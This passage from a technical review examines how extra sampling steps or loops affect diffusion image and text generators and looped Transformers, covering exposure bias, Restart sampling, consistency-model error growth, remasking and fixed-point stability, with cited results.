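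Even so, exposure bias affects how much extra evaluations improve the output. Bai and her co-authors argue that adding ordinary steps only continues a path that has already drifted. Their method takes a provisional step, uses the network to make a new guess at the less noisy state, then returns to the original state and redoes the step with that guess. They tested it on a model that generates bedroom pictures, starting from six evaluations. Using additional evaluations for this correction gave an FID of 11.38, compared with 20.57 when the same number were used for ordinary steps with the same solver.

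The researchers used FID to choose which steps to correct, which biases the comparison in the method's favour. However, recall, which measures variety and was not used to choose the steps, also rose from 0.521 to 0.614. Discretisation error is still large with so few steps, so some of the gain may come from solving the equation more accurately rather than from reducing exposure bias.

Training can also reduce the mismatch. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, start from a noisy version of a real picture, let the model take one step, and mix different amounts of noise back into the result. They then train the model to head from these slightly wrong states towards the original picture. If $z'$ is such a state, $\sigma$ its noise level and $z_0$ the clean picture, the correct direction is

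$$v = \frac{z'-z_0}{\sigma}$$

On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt describes, the model scored 0.63 before fine-tuning, 0.70 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.78 after the new kind. Both ran for 10,000 iterations, but the new kind also trained on additional noisy states in each iteration, so part of the gain could come from the extra training.

### Adding noise back

Many samplers do not follow the ODE alone. At each step they also remove some extra noise and put fresh noise in its place. The equation for such a sampler is a stochastic differential equation (SDE). In the notation above, with $t$ running downwards, it is

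$$dx = \frac{x-D(x;t)}{t}\,dt + \beta(t)\,\big(x-D(x;t)\big)\,dt + \sqrt{2\beta(t)}\;t\,d\omega$$

The first term is the ODE. The second removes additional noise, the third adds random noise $d\omega$, and $\beta(t)$ sets how quickly new noise replaces old. With a perfect network and infinitely small steps, the ODE and the SDE would produce the same distribution of pictures.

When the network is imperfect, adding fresh noise helps because it partly hides earlier mistakes, so the sampler can redo those features. Xu et al. call this contraction, because it brings the distribution of sampled pictures closer to the correct one. However, the noise also increases discretisation error. A basic SDE step of length $\delta$ has a local error of order $\delta^{3/2}$, compared with $\delta^2$ for an Euler step on the ODE, so stochastic samplers need more steps before the benefit outweighs this error.

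In Khan's tests on an older CIFAR-10 model, the stochastic sampler's FID was 20.16 points worse than the deterministic sampler's at 10 steps and 0.52 points worse at 100, but 1.13 points better at 200.

Replacing too much noise during sampling also damages images. Karras et al. found that it gradually removed detail with every dataset and network they tried, and shifted colours towards oversaturation at very high and very low noise levels. They saw no such damage with denoisers computed exactly from the training images, so the network is probably the cause. They suspect that networks tend to remove slightly too much noise because training them to minimise squared error pulls their outputs towards an average. Adding slightly more noise than the theory specifies restored some of the detail.

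The amount of noise that helps depends on the model. For older CIFAR-10 models at 511 evaluations, stochastic sampling was much better than deterministic sampling. For the improved CIFAR-10 model that Karras et al. trained, adding any noise during sampling made FID worse. On 64×64 ImageNet images, a more varied dataset, their improved model still benefited from added noise, but the best amount was smaller than for its predecessor.

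### Restart sampling

Xu and his co-authors designed a sampler called Restart that separates the two effects. It follows the ODE down to a low noise level $t_{\min}$, adds enough fresh noise in a single step to return to a higher level $t_{\max}$, and follows the ODE down again. It repeats this loop $K$ times before finishing the image. Only the descents need network evaluations, not the added noise. Increasing $K$ therefore lengthens the process, as adding a loop does in a looped Transformer.

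They proved an upper limit on the remaining error. Let $E$ be the mismatch between the sampler's pictures and correctly noised real ones when it first reaches $t_{\max}$, $B$ a bound on the size of the pictures, $\delta$ the step length and $\epsilon$ the approximation error. After $K$ restarts, the distance $W$ between the generated and correct distributions at $t_{\min}$ satisfies

$$W \le B\,E\,(1-\lambda)^K + (K+1)\cdot O(\delta+\epsilon)\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min})$$

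for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, provided that $K$ is not too large.

The first term shrinks with every restart. The proof pairs a picture from the sampler with one that started from the correct distribution, and chooses the noise for each to maximize the chance that the two become identical. Once identical, they stay identical, because the sampler treats them the same way. If the chance of becoming identical is at least $\lambda$ per restart, the probability that a pair still differs after $K$ restarts is at most $(1-\lambda)^K$.

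The second term grows because each descent makes new errors, and there are $K+1$ descents including the original one.

Suppose the starting error $BE$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and each descent adds 0.05 of error. The bound is then $0.5^K + 0.05(K+1)$. It falls from 1.05 with no restarts to 0.60 at $K=1$, 0.40 at $K=2$ and 0.31 at $K=4$, then rises to 0.33 at $K=5$ and 0.55 at $K=10$. It rises at $K=5$ because the fifth restart removes only about 0.03 of the old error and adds 0.05. If the starting error were 0.3, the bound would be lowest at two restarts, so a better model should reach its turning point sooner.

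The true error could be much lower than the bound, and it could reach its minimum at a different $K$ or keep falling. The measurements still have the predicted shape. On CIFAR-10, FID first improved and then worsened as Xu and his co-authors increased $K$, and it started to worsen at a smaller $K$ for EDM than for a weaker model. With a suitable $K$, Restart gave EDM an FID of 1.90 with 43 evaluations, slightly better than 1.97 for the ODE and clearly better than 2.27 for the usual stochastic sampler with 63 evaluations. A small number of well-placed restarts can therefore help even a model that ordinary stochastic sampling harms.

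Khan tested a different way of going back up the noise scale, in which the sampler mostly re-adds the noise that the network has just identified instead of drawing fresh noise. None of the schedules improved FID. At 100 evaluations, a schedule that went up and down several times worsened FID by 1.31 points for the older CIFAR-10 model and by 0.04 for the under-trained flow model, and made no measurable difference for EDM. Khan kept the total budget fixed, so these figures include the effect of having fewer evaluations left for ordinary denoising. Repeating part of the path without new randomness seems to waste computation, and with a poor network it also seems to make the outputs worse.

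### The decline at high step counts

In *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules*, Esteves and Makadia (2026) found clearer declines while trying to save steps. A noise schedule is the list of noise levels a sampler passes through. Standard schedules spend some steps at levels where the noise hides everything or changes almost nothing. Esteves and Makadia instead fitted the schedule to each picture's power spectrum, which measures how much of the picture is coarse structure and how much is fine detail. Since no picture exists when sampling starts, a small extra model predicts the spectrum from the prompt.

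They trained text-to-image models with this schedule and with the schedule from an earlier model, SiD2, and compared the generated images with photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. They also reported sFID, a version of FID that is more sensitive to where things are in the picture because it uses features from earlier layers of the classifier.

| Steps | FID, new schedule | sFID, new schedule | FID, SiD2 | sFID, SiD2 |
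|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.18 | 15.2 | – | – |
| 96 | 7.08 | 14.9 | – | – |
| 128 | 7.14 | 14.4 | 7.75 | 17.3 |
| 160 | 7.31 | 14.2 | 7.56 | 16.2 |
| 256 | 7.83 | 13.9 | 7.85 | 14.9 |

With the new schedule, FID is best at 96 steps and 0.75 points worse at 256. The SiD2 model's FID also gets worse after 160 steps, so the new schedule did not create the problem. But sFID improves up to 256 steps for both models, so whether the extra steps make the images worse depends on the metric.

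The choice of reference pictures may contribute to the disagreement. The models were trained on a different dataset, and the spectra of the pictures they generated did not quite match those of MS-COCO. Giving the sampler the true spectrum of each test photograph lowered the best FID from 7.08 to 6.55. More steps make a sampler's output more faithful to what its model has learned, but not necessarily closer to MS-COCO.

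This cannot be the whole explanation, because FID also got worse on ImageNet, where the researchers used the training images as the reference. At 128 by 128 pixels, the FID of the most computation-heavy version of their model rose from 1.30 at 160 steps to 1.85 at 512. The corresponding SiD2 model reached 1.30 at 512 steps, then slowly worsened to 1.43 at 4,096. sFID also got worse on this test.

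Esteves and Makadia attribute the decline to a loss of diversity, meaning that the generated pictures cover less of the variety in the real ones. They saw no drop in visual quality. They also point to recall (the share of real pictures that have a similar generated one), which fell while precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble a real one) barely changed. These numbers are weak evidence, because between 160 and 512 steps precision fell twice as much (from 0.731 to 0.721) as recall (from 0.642 to 0.637).

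An experiment with added noise supports their explanation better. Their stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at each step, in an amount controlled by $\gamma$. When they raised $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.5, FID no longer got worse with more steps within the range they tested. It fell from 1.58 at 256 steps to 1.28 at 512, slightly better than the previous best. But the extra noise hurt results at lower step counts, raising FID from 1.33 to 2.99 at 128 steps, and it made the SiD2 model significantly worse.

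The formula for the noise suggests that this remedy postpones the decline and does not cure it. In a step from noise level $\sigma_t$ down to $\sigma_s$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the added noise by

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)^{0.2}$$

The factor matters when steps are large, because $\sigma_t$ is then well above $\sigma_s$, but it gets close to 1 as steps shrink and the two levels become almost equal. The total extra noise over a run is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps, so with enough steps the two settings become the same sampler.

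On this reading, each setting has a step count at which the added noise just offsets the network's tendency to make pictures too uniform. With fewer steps there is too much noise, and with more there is too little. The two effects would cancel as they do in the example with single numbers, although the researchers did not test for this. Their results with $\gamma = 0.5$ are also close to those of the SiD2 model at every step count from 32 to 512, and SiD2's results began to worsen only after 512.

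Esteves and Makadia conjecture that stronger models are more susceptible to this decline. Their text-to-image models, trained on far more data, began to decline at lower step counts than their ImageNet models. On ImageNet, the decline was clearest where the heaviest model had the easiest task. But the text-to-image tests also used different prompts and reference pictures, so model strength is only one of several possible reasons for the earlier decline.

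Khan's results do not fit a general rule of this kind. EDM, the strongest of the three models in that study, stayed flat between 25 and 100 evaluations with Heun's method, while the under-trained flow model declined. The study used deterministic samplers to make very small pictures, so the conjecture could still hold for stochastic samplers. Testing it would require models of different strengths, trained on the same pictures and run with the same sampler over a very wide range of steps, because a slow decline is easy to miss. The SiD2 model on ImageNet, for example, lost only 0.03 points when the number of steps doubled from 512 to 1,024.

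## Few-step image generators and diffusion over text

A consistency model is an image generator that learns to turn a noisy picture at any noise level directly into the corresponding clean picture. It can make an image with a single network evaluation. Because this leaves no noise to remove, using more evaluations requires the sampler to add fresh noise to the finished picture, less than it started with, before the model removes it again. Each further step repeats this at a lower noise level.

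Extra steps can make a consistency sampler's output worse, even with a perfectly accurate solver, because each step is another jump with its own error. An ordinary sampler instead uses extra steps to divide one path into finer pieces.

### The multi-step theorem

Sabour, Fidler and Kreis (2025), in *Align Your Flow*, proved a result about this for data that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. They write a noisy sample as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + tz$, where $x_0$ is the clean sample and $z$ is pure noise, so $t$ now runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (all noise). Let $f^*$ be the perfect consistency model. The theorem states that for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there exists an imperfect model $f$ with

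$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x_t,t) - f^*(x_t,t)\rVert^2 < \delta \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1]$$

and an integer $N$ such that increasing the number of sampling steps beyond $N$ increases the Wasserstein-2 distance between the generated samples and the data. For two bell curves with the same mean, that distance depends only on the difference between their standard deviations.

The theorem shows only that at every level of accuracy, some consistency model gets worse with more steps. The proof uses one particular family of models with equally spaced noise levels, for which the variance of the output grows without limit as the number of steps increases. The paper describes the result more broadly. The abstract describes the decline as inevitable, and the text introducing the theorem applies it to imperfect consistency models however accurate they are.

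### How the errors build up

In the Gaussian case, the perfect model just rescales each noisy sample so that the standard deviation is $c$. Suppose an imperfect model overscales by a fraction $\eta$, and let $h_k$ be the variance of its output after $k$ jumps, divided by the true variance $c^2$. After the first jump, $h_1 = (1+\eta)^2$.

Adding noise up to level $s$ gives a variance of $(1-s)^2c^2h_k + s^2$, where correctly noised data would have $(1-s)^2c^2 + s^2$. The ratio of the two is $1 + \lambda(s)(h_k - 1)$, with

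$$\lambda(s) = \frac{(1-s)^2c^2}{(1-s)^2c^2+s^2}$$

so $\lambda(s)$ is the share of the old error that survives the new noise. The next jump overscales again:

$$h_{k+1} = (1+\eta)^2\,\big[1+\lambda(s)(h_k-1)\big]$$

This example uses $c = 0.5$ and a model that overscales by 2% at every noise level. If the sampler returns to $s = 0.1$ each time, $\lambda$ is 0.953, so nearly all of the old error survives and each jump adds about 0.04 to the relative variance. After the first three jumps it is 1.040, 1.080 and 1.120, and it would eventually settle at about 5.7. If the sampler returns to $s = 0.5$ instead, $\lambda$ is only 0.2, and the relative variance goes from 1.040 to 1.049 to 1.051, where it stays. Heavy re-noising removes old errors because it covers up most of the picture that contained them.

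If the overscaling is the same at every noise level, a second jump never helps. A second jump can help if the model is more accurate at lower noise, as in Sabour and colleagues' proof, where the overscaling is proportional to $t$. If the overscaling is 2% at $t = 1$ and 1% at $t = 0.5$, one jump leaves 4.0% too much variance. Re-noising to $t = 0.5$ cuts that excess to 0.8%, and the second jump adds 2.0%, for a total of 2.8%. Further steps have to use lighter noise, which erases less of the excess.

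The first row of results below continues this calculation with equally spaced noise levels. In the second row, the overscaling also starts at 2% but shrinks with the cube of $t$.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess variance, overscaling proportional to $t$ | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Excess variance, overscaling proportional to $t^3$ | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

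In the first row, two steps are best, though three give practically the same result. Sabour and colleagues also found two steps best for a standard deviation of 0.5. The model in the second row is imperfect too, but it keeps improving with more steps. So whether a consistency model gets worse with more steps depends on how quickly its error shrinks at low noise, and the theorem doesn't establish which case applies to a real image model.

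Other theoretical work suggests that the benefit of extra steps levels off early. *Convergence Of Consistency Model With Multistep Sampling Under General Data Assumptions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on the error for data of bounded size $R$. The limit is of order $\epsilon \log(R^3/\epsilon^2)$ for one step and $\epsilon \log(R^2/\epsilon)$ for two, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the model is from giving consistent answers along a path. When $\epsilon$ is very small, the second limit is half the first, and the analysis gives no clear reason to expect much from a third step. *Convergence Guarantee for Consistency Models* (Lyu, Chen and Feng, 2023) had earlier found a limit that nears its minimum within a few steps if the noise levels are well chosen. Neither result conflicts with the theorem, since an upper limit can level off while the actual error below it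 rises.

Sabour and colleagues report that consistency models trained on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels produce worse images, as measured by FID, after only a few sampling steps.

### Flow maps

A flow map is a network that can jump between any two noise levels, so it never has to finish the picture and then spoil it with new noise. Sabour and colleagues write the jump from $t$ to a lower level $s$ as

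$$f(x_t,t,s) = x_t + (s-t)\,F(x_t,t,s)$$

where $F$ is the network's output. As in an ordinary deterministic sampler, an error in $F$ counts in proportion to the length of the jump, and the jumps from $t=1$ to $t=0$ have a total length of 1 however many there are. A consistency model always jumps the whole way to zero. With ten equally spaced steps, its jumps have a total length of 5.5, and only the re-noising in between keeps all those errors from adding up.

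A flow map that takes very many small jumps becomes an ordinary Euler sampler. Its output quality can still level off because of approximation error, or even get worse if errors that cancelled at low step counts stop cancelling, but it no longer accumulates error from repeated full-length jumps.

Sabour and colleagues trained flow maps to imitate existing diffusion models. On 64-by-64 ImageNet pictures, FID was 2.98 with one step, 1.25 with two, 1.15 with four and 1.12 with eight, using the best settings they found for guidance and sampler randomness. In their conclusion, they say they prove that flow maps stay effective at every step count, but their theorems about flow maps concern training, and the evidence on step counts comes from experiments.

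The flexibility somewhat reduces quality at a single step, where a leading consistency model did better, scoring 2.44. On the larger pictures, the flow map scored 1.70 with four steps, still worse than the 1.34 from a teacher of the same size that used 126 evaluations.

### Where the steps go

The placement of a step also matters in the calculation above. With overscaling proportional to $t$, a second jump from $t = 0.5$ lowers the excess variance from 4.0% to 2.8%, but one from $t = 0.1$ raises it to 4.3%.

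In *StocBench*, Pfister, Holzschuh and Thuerey (2026) found a similar dependence in simulated fluid flow. Their models take a snapshot of a turbulent two-dimensional flow and predict the next one. In the stochastic version of the task, random forces that are not in the model's input stir the fluid, so the model has to produce the right range of outcomes. In the deterministic version, the input includes the forces, and only one outcome is correct. For each of 48 starting states, they compared 3,000 predictions with the simulator's results.

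In the stochastic task, a consistency model was already close to its best after one jump from the highest of 100 noise levels. A second jump from near the top of the range slightly improved the average prediction, and more jumps did not help. Schedules that spread many jumps over the whole range did worse on both the average and the spread of outcomes. In the deterministic task, one jump was not enough, and evenly spread schedules worked best. The most useful second jump started from level 97 in the stochastic task and from level 50 in the deterministic one. By the noise schedule's formula, the noise at these levels is about 72 and 2.6 times as large as the variation in the data. A second jump from level 97 therefore discards almost everything from the first, while one from level 50 can build on it.

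The same benchmark contains a plausible example of errors cancelling out. DPM-2, an ordinary diffusion sampler, estimated the spread of outcomes best with only 20 evaluations and did worse with more. The researchers suggest that coarse steps made its predictions too varied, which offset the network's tendency to make them too uniform. They measured the spread directly and did find it too large at low budgets.

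### Filling in masked text

Diffusion can also generate text. In masked diffusion, the most common version, the "noise" is a mask token that hides words. The sampler starts with a fully masked text of a set length. At each step, the network takes the whole text as input and outputs probabilities for the word at every masked position. The sampler then fills in some positions and leaves the rest masked.

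In the basic version described in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the sampler picks which positions to fill at random. With the usual schedule and $k$ steps left, each masked position has a one in $k$ chance of being filled next. Practical systems choose positions by other rules. *Dynin-Omni* (2026), for instance, keeps the network's most confident predictions and works through the text in blocks from left to right.

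In either case, the sampler never changes a word once it has filled it in, which makes filling in several words at once risky. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, give the example of a text that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". A sampler that fills both positions in the same step chooses each word without knowing the other, so it can write "She sell" and cannot correct it. If the two openings are equally likely, half of the results will be ungrammatical. Filling the positions in separate steps avoids the problem.

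More steps help, then, because the sampler adds fewer words at the same time. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves an upper bound on sampling error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps, down to a floor set by the network's training error. Text whose words depend more strongly on each other needs more steps. Once the sampler adds words one at a time, further steps don't help. If it takes 10,000 steps to write 1,024 tokens, at least 8,976 of those steps change nothing. In theory, output quality for this kind of sampler should rise with the number of steps and then stay flat.

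How soon the gains from extra steps level off depends on the measure. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (2025) tested masked diffusion on artificial languages with strict rules. About 64 steps were enough to match an ordinary language model on generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to another model (lower means more predictable). Producing sequences with no errors took far more steps, because a single wrong token makes the whole sequence incorrect.

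Some steps also matter more than others. *Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal* (2026) replaced a quarter of a sampler's 1,000 steps with a network a third as deep. Perplexity worsened most when the shallower network handled steps in the middle and least when it handled the first 125 and last 125.

### Answers that appear and disappear

Although finished words cannot change, the answer can still appear to change during a run, because at every step the network also provisionally guesses all the words that are still masked. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) recorded these guesses while LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, wrote 128-token answers in 64 steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 68.5% of the final answers were right, but 80.5% of the problems had a right answer at some step. In one run, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55,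 but its final answer was 2.

The 12-point gap is weak evidence of harmful overthinking because, as with the "optimal length" for reasoning traces, picking the right step requires the answer key. Average accuracy generally rose during the run. When the researchers chose answers by a vote among the guesses from all the steps, which needs no answer key, accuracy rose by an average of only 1.5% over four benchmarks. Some right answers do get lost, but most of the gap seems impossible to close without knowing which guesses are right.

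Many of the later steps are redundant because the right answer is often already visible halfway through. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a decoder named Prophet that fills in all the remaining words at once when the network scores its first choice well above its second. This reduced the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4.

### Letting the sampler change its mind

The remasking sampler by Wang, Schiff and their co-authors can revise finished words. At each step, it masks each finished word again with probability $\sigma$ and fills in masked positions slightly faster to make up for it. Suppose 80% of a text is finished and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The sampler then masks 4% of the text again and fills in a fifth of the masked 20%, which is also 4%, so the text stays 80% finished. It can repeat this for as long as the user wants, so steps beyond the length of the text are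 no longer wasted.

The researchers used existing networks without retraining them and generated texts of 1,024 tokens. They measured quality with MAUVE, a score that compares generated with human text and takes variety into account. Quality kept improving with more steps and almost matched that of an ordinary language model with the same architecture. Remasking does for text roughly what added noise does for images. It lets the sampler redo its mistakes, but it can also remove good words. The researchers expect the network to find a good word again in most cases, using the surrounding text, but they note that remasking can do harm in some phases of a run. One of their versions starts remasking only once there is a reasonable draft.

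Another way to avoid early commitments is to run diffusion on lists of numbers that represent the text and turn them into words only at the end. With this approach, results mostly level off as steps increase. In *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), average performance was nearly flat after 16 to 32 steps. *ViLFlow* (2026) reports a small peak for image captions. The score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, was 104.5 with 16 steps, 107.2 with 32 and 106.0 with 64. The drop is several times the variation between random seeds, but the score on METEOR, a similar measure, rose slightly from 27.37 to 27.44.

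### Better scores from rounding errors

Zheng, Chen and their co-authors found a case in which more steps made text much worse while its score improved. Earlier work had reported that masked diffusion models overtake ordinary language models on generative perplexity, given enough steps. Zheng and colleagues saw this happen at around 2,000 steps, and with nearly 50,000 steps perplexity fell below 15, which is exceptionally low. But the text had become extremely repetitive, and one passage consisted largely of the word "lane". Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low.

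They traced the problem to the way the software draws random words. For each option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, including the option of leaving the position masked, it draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and picks the option with the highest value of

$$\log \pi_i - \log(-\log u_i)$$

An unlikely word can be chosen only if its $u_i$ is extremely close to 1. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, which limits the second term to 16.6. As a result, some unlikely words that should occasionally be chosen never are.

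Extra steps make this worse because they divide each word's chance of appearing into smaller portions. Zheng and colleagues derive a formula in which a word with a chance of $p$ at a given step keeps roughly $\exp(-e^{-16.6}/p)$ of that chance. A word to which the network gives a probability of 0.3% keeps about 98% of its chance at the start of a 1,000-step run. At the start of a 50,000-step run, it keeps only 37%, and rarer words practically disappear.

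The explanation was tested on eight texts from each of three versions of the software, generated using 2,048 steps. Entropy here measures the variety of words in a text.

| Number format | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit limit imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |

With 64-bit numbers, variety returned to normal and the models' perplexity was around 100, compared with less than 40 for an ordinary language model of the same design. Imposing the limit on the 64-bit version brought back the low perplexity and low variety, so the limit was the cause.

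## Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly

Looped networks such as Huginn, also called recurrent-depth networks, can run past their trained depth, the number of loops used in training. Whether the extra loops help depends on what the repeated layers do to a hidden state that already holds the right answer.

### Fixed points

Ideally, the block would leave such a state alone. A state $s^*$ that the block returns unchanged is called a fixed point:

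$$R(e, s^*) = s^*$$

Here $R$ is the block and $e$ is the network's representation of the input. Once the state reaches a fixed point, further loops don't change the output.

The state is certain to approach a single fixed point, from any start, if the block is a contraction. This means that it brings any two states $a$ and $b$ closer together by at least a constant factor $q$:

$$\lVert R(e,a)-R(e,b)\rVert \le q\,\lVert a-b\rVert, \quad q<1$$

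For example, suppose the state is a single number and each loop replaces $s$ with $0.5s + 3$. A state that starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards the fixed point, 6. If each loop instead replaces $s$ with $1.1s - 0.6$, 6 is still a fixed point, but a state that starts at 6.1 moves away from it, to 6.11 and then 6.121. Some diffusion samplers get contraction from added noise, but in a looped network it has to come from the repeated block.

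Contraction makes the answer stable, but not necessarily correct. Repeatedly applying the rule $0.5s + 3$ leads to 6 for every question, because the rule does not depend on the question. Repeatedly applying $0.5s + e$ leads to $2e$, which is correct if the task is to double the input $e$ but wrong if the task is to triple it.

Labovich (2026) proved in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that the first problem is general. If a looped network receives the input only at the start, then for almost all settings of its weights, its fixed points form a countable list that does not depend on the input. The input can only determine which of them the network reaches. Even this is hard to learn, because near a stable fixed point the input's effect on the state shrinks exponentially with each loop.

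### Puzzle networks and input recall

Researchers first ran looped networks for more loops than they were trained with in the hope of solving harder problems. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained small image-processing networks on easy mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums. For prefix sums, the network reads a string of bits and marks at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. Networks trained with 20 loops on 9-by-9 mazes solved about half of 13-by-13 mazes with 20 loops and over 70% with 25. The gains on chess were modest.

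Extra loops already showed small signs of harm. In one maze, the output was correct for two loops, and then a few pixels flipped. On mazes and prefix sums of the training size, extra loops lowered accuracy by tenths of a percentage point. The main tests could have missed further losses, because Schwarzschild and colleagues scored the output from the loop where the network's confidence was highest.

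Bansal and colleagues ran similar networks for longer and saw accuracy collapse. On 13-by-13 mazes, the older design's accuracy peaked at about 86% near loop 40. They suspected that small distortions built up with each loop until the network's state no longer contained the puzzle. Their main remedy, input recall (also called input injection), feeds the original puzzle back in at every loop. They combined it with progressive training, in which the network first runs for a random number of loops without learning and then learns to reach the solution from there. This discourages behaviour that works only at a particular loop.

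The table gives the best accuracy each version reached at any loop count.

| | 59-by-59 mazes | 512-bit prefix sums | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive training only | 0% | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Input recall only | 82.7% | 96.2% | 82.1% |
| Both | 97.3% | 97.1% | 82.7% |

Recall accounted for most of the improvement on mazes and prefix sums. On chess, the networks reached similar peak accuracy, but only those with both remedies maintained it. The others became much less accurate after about 70 loops.

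With recall, a network can also repair a damaged hidden state. Bansal and colleagues ran networks for 50 loops on one maze, then replaced the hidden state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze at least 97% of the time, while networks without recall never did. They also used 2,000 loops to solve 74% of a set of 201-by-201 mazes, and 20,000 loops to solve a single 801-by-801 maze.

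### Peaks at the trained depth

Looped language models show the same decline. Ouro, which has no input recall, was trained with four loops. In *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested its 1.4-billion-parameter version with more than four.

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 44.0 | 35.8 | 16.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.3 | 64.6 | 53.1 |
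| WinoGrande (common sense) | 71.8 | 69.4 | 65.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 81.6 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

LoopVL, a looped model that also reads images, did even worse. Its score on chart questions fell from 76.3 to 14.7 when its effective depth doubled.

An experiment in *SanSi* (2026) suggests that the number of loops used in training determines where the decline starts. A decision model trained with four loops fell from 70.8% at loop 4 to 69.6% at loop 8. A version trained with eight loops stayed flat from loop 4 to loop 8, then fell from 72.0% at loop 8 to 70.1% at loop 16. Part of the decline may come from how the researchers read out the answers, because loops beyond those used in training have no output layer, so the researchers had to reuse an existing one.

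Performance doesn't always peak exactly at the trained depth. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a finite "extrapolation window" on graph problems, in which loops beyond the trained depth still help with harder graphs.

Training with several loop counts makes a model's performance less sensitive to the number of loops used at inference. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), a model trained only with two passes was usable only with two, while one trained with a random choice of two, three or four had a flat loss over the range in which its state settled. *dLoop* (2026) reports a similar result for a text diffusion model trained with zero to three extra loops. The model's score on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.15% with two extra loops, was 78.17% with three, and stayed near 78% at loop counts not used in training. Varied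 training prevented a collapse in this model, but using more than two extra loops didn't improve the score.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such peaks in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. They trained small looped Transformers to simulate a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and follows a table of rules given in the prompt. The networks worked out one position per loop, so the answer for the 32nd symbol first appeared at loop 32. When training checked only that answer at that loop, accuracy fell from 100% at loop 32 to 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% at loop 64. Training had not rewarded the networks for keeping the answer after loop 32.

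In another version, training still checked the output at loop 32, but for one randomly chosen position in each example. The answer for position 10, for instance, appears at loop 10, so the network has to preserve it for 22 more loops to be marked correct. These networks were still right 99.8% of the time at loop 64. Varying the loop at which training checked the last answer also raised accuracy at loop 64, from 30.0% to 85.6%, with the same average number of loops.

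An adaptation of progressive training did not help. Two of three networks never properly learned the task, and the third's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.6% by loop 96. A control that checked answers at the same random loops, but learned from all loops instead of only the later ones, was still 97.9% accurate at loop 64. Varying the depth may therefore be the useful part of progressive training. But the experiment used one artificial task, three networks per method, and a different architecture from that of Bansal and colleagues.

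### Networks that settle and networks that drift

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tracked the hidden states of four language models for 128 loops. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting. This matches earlier tests, in which extra loops lowered Ouro's accuracy but maintained or improved Huginn's.

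The three models that settle all use input recall. In untrained networks with random weights, every design without recall was unstable. Even with recall, a network with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers (which rescale the state to limit its size) was unstable.

The four models differ in many other ways, so Blayney and colleagues also trained a set of small models that differed mainly in a single multiplier, $\rho$. Leaving out the nonlinear part of the block, each loop updates the state as

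$$s_{i+1} = \rho\, s_i + B e$$

where $B$ is a learned matrix. With $\rho = 0.25$, a quarter of the old state carries over, and the models predicted text about equally well beyond the trained range of up to 16 loops. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse outside that range. This is good evidence that drift causes at least some of the decline. It concerns text prediction, though, and the researchers say it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

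A state can also appear to settle while the output is still changing. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* reports that when a block is run past its trained depth, the state's direction can change less and less while its size keeps growing. The paper concludes that a stopping rule should be based on the output, unless training has made the state and the output settle together.

### Ways to keep the answer stable

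Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use residual scaling. Between loops, their network shrinks the state by multiplying it by a learned factor $\alpha$, then adds the input back in. If one pass through the layers stretches the difference between two states by at most a factor $\lambda$, the loop is a contraction whenever $\alpha\lambda < 1$. For instance, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, each loop shrinks differences to at most 0.9 of their size.

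Too strong a contraction limits what the network can compute, so Movahedi and colleagues let training adjust $\alpha$, which gives up the guarantee of convergence. Some states then circle a fixed point without reaching it. To prevent this, they damp the updates, moving the state only part of the way to the block's output. Suppose each loop multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $-1.2$, so the state overshoots further every time. Moving only halfway changes the multiplier to $0.5 \times (-1.2) + 0.5 = -0.1$, and the state converges quickly. The network stops once its state has almost stopped changing. It beat other models of its size (7 million parameters) on Sudoku, mazes, abstract visual puzzles and a task that requires keeping track of a changing state.

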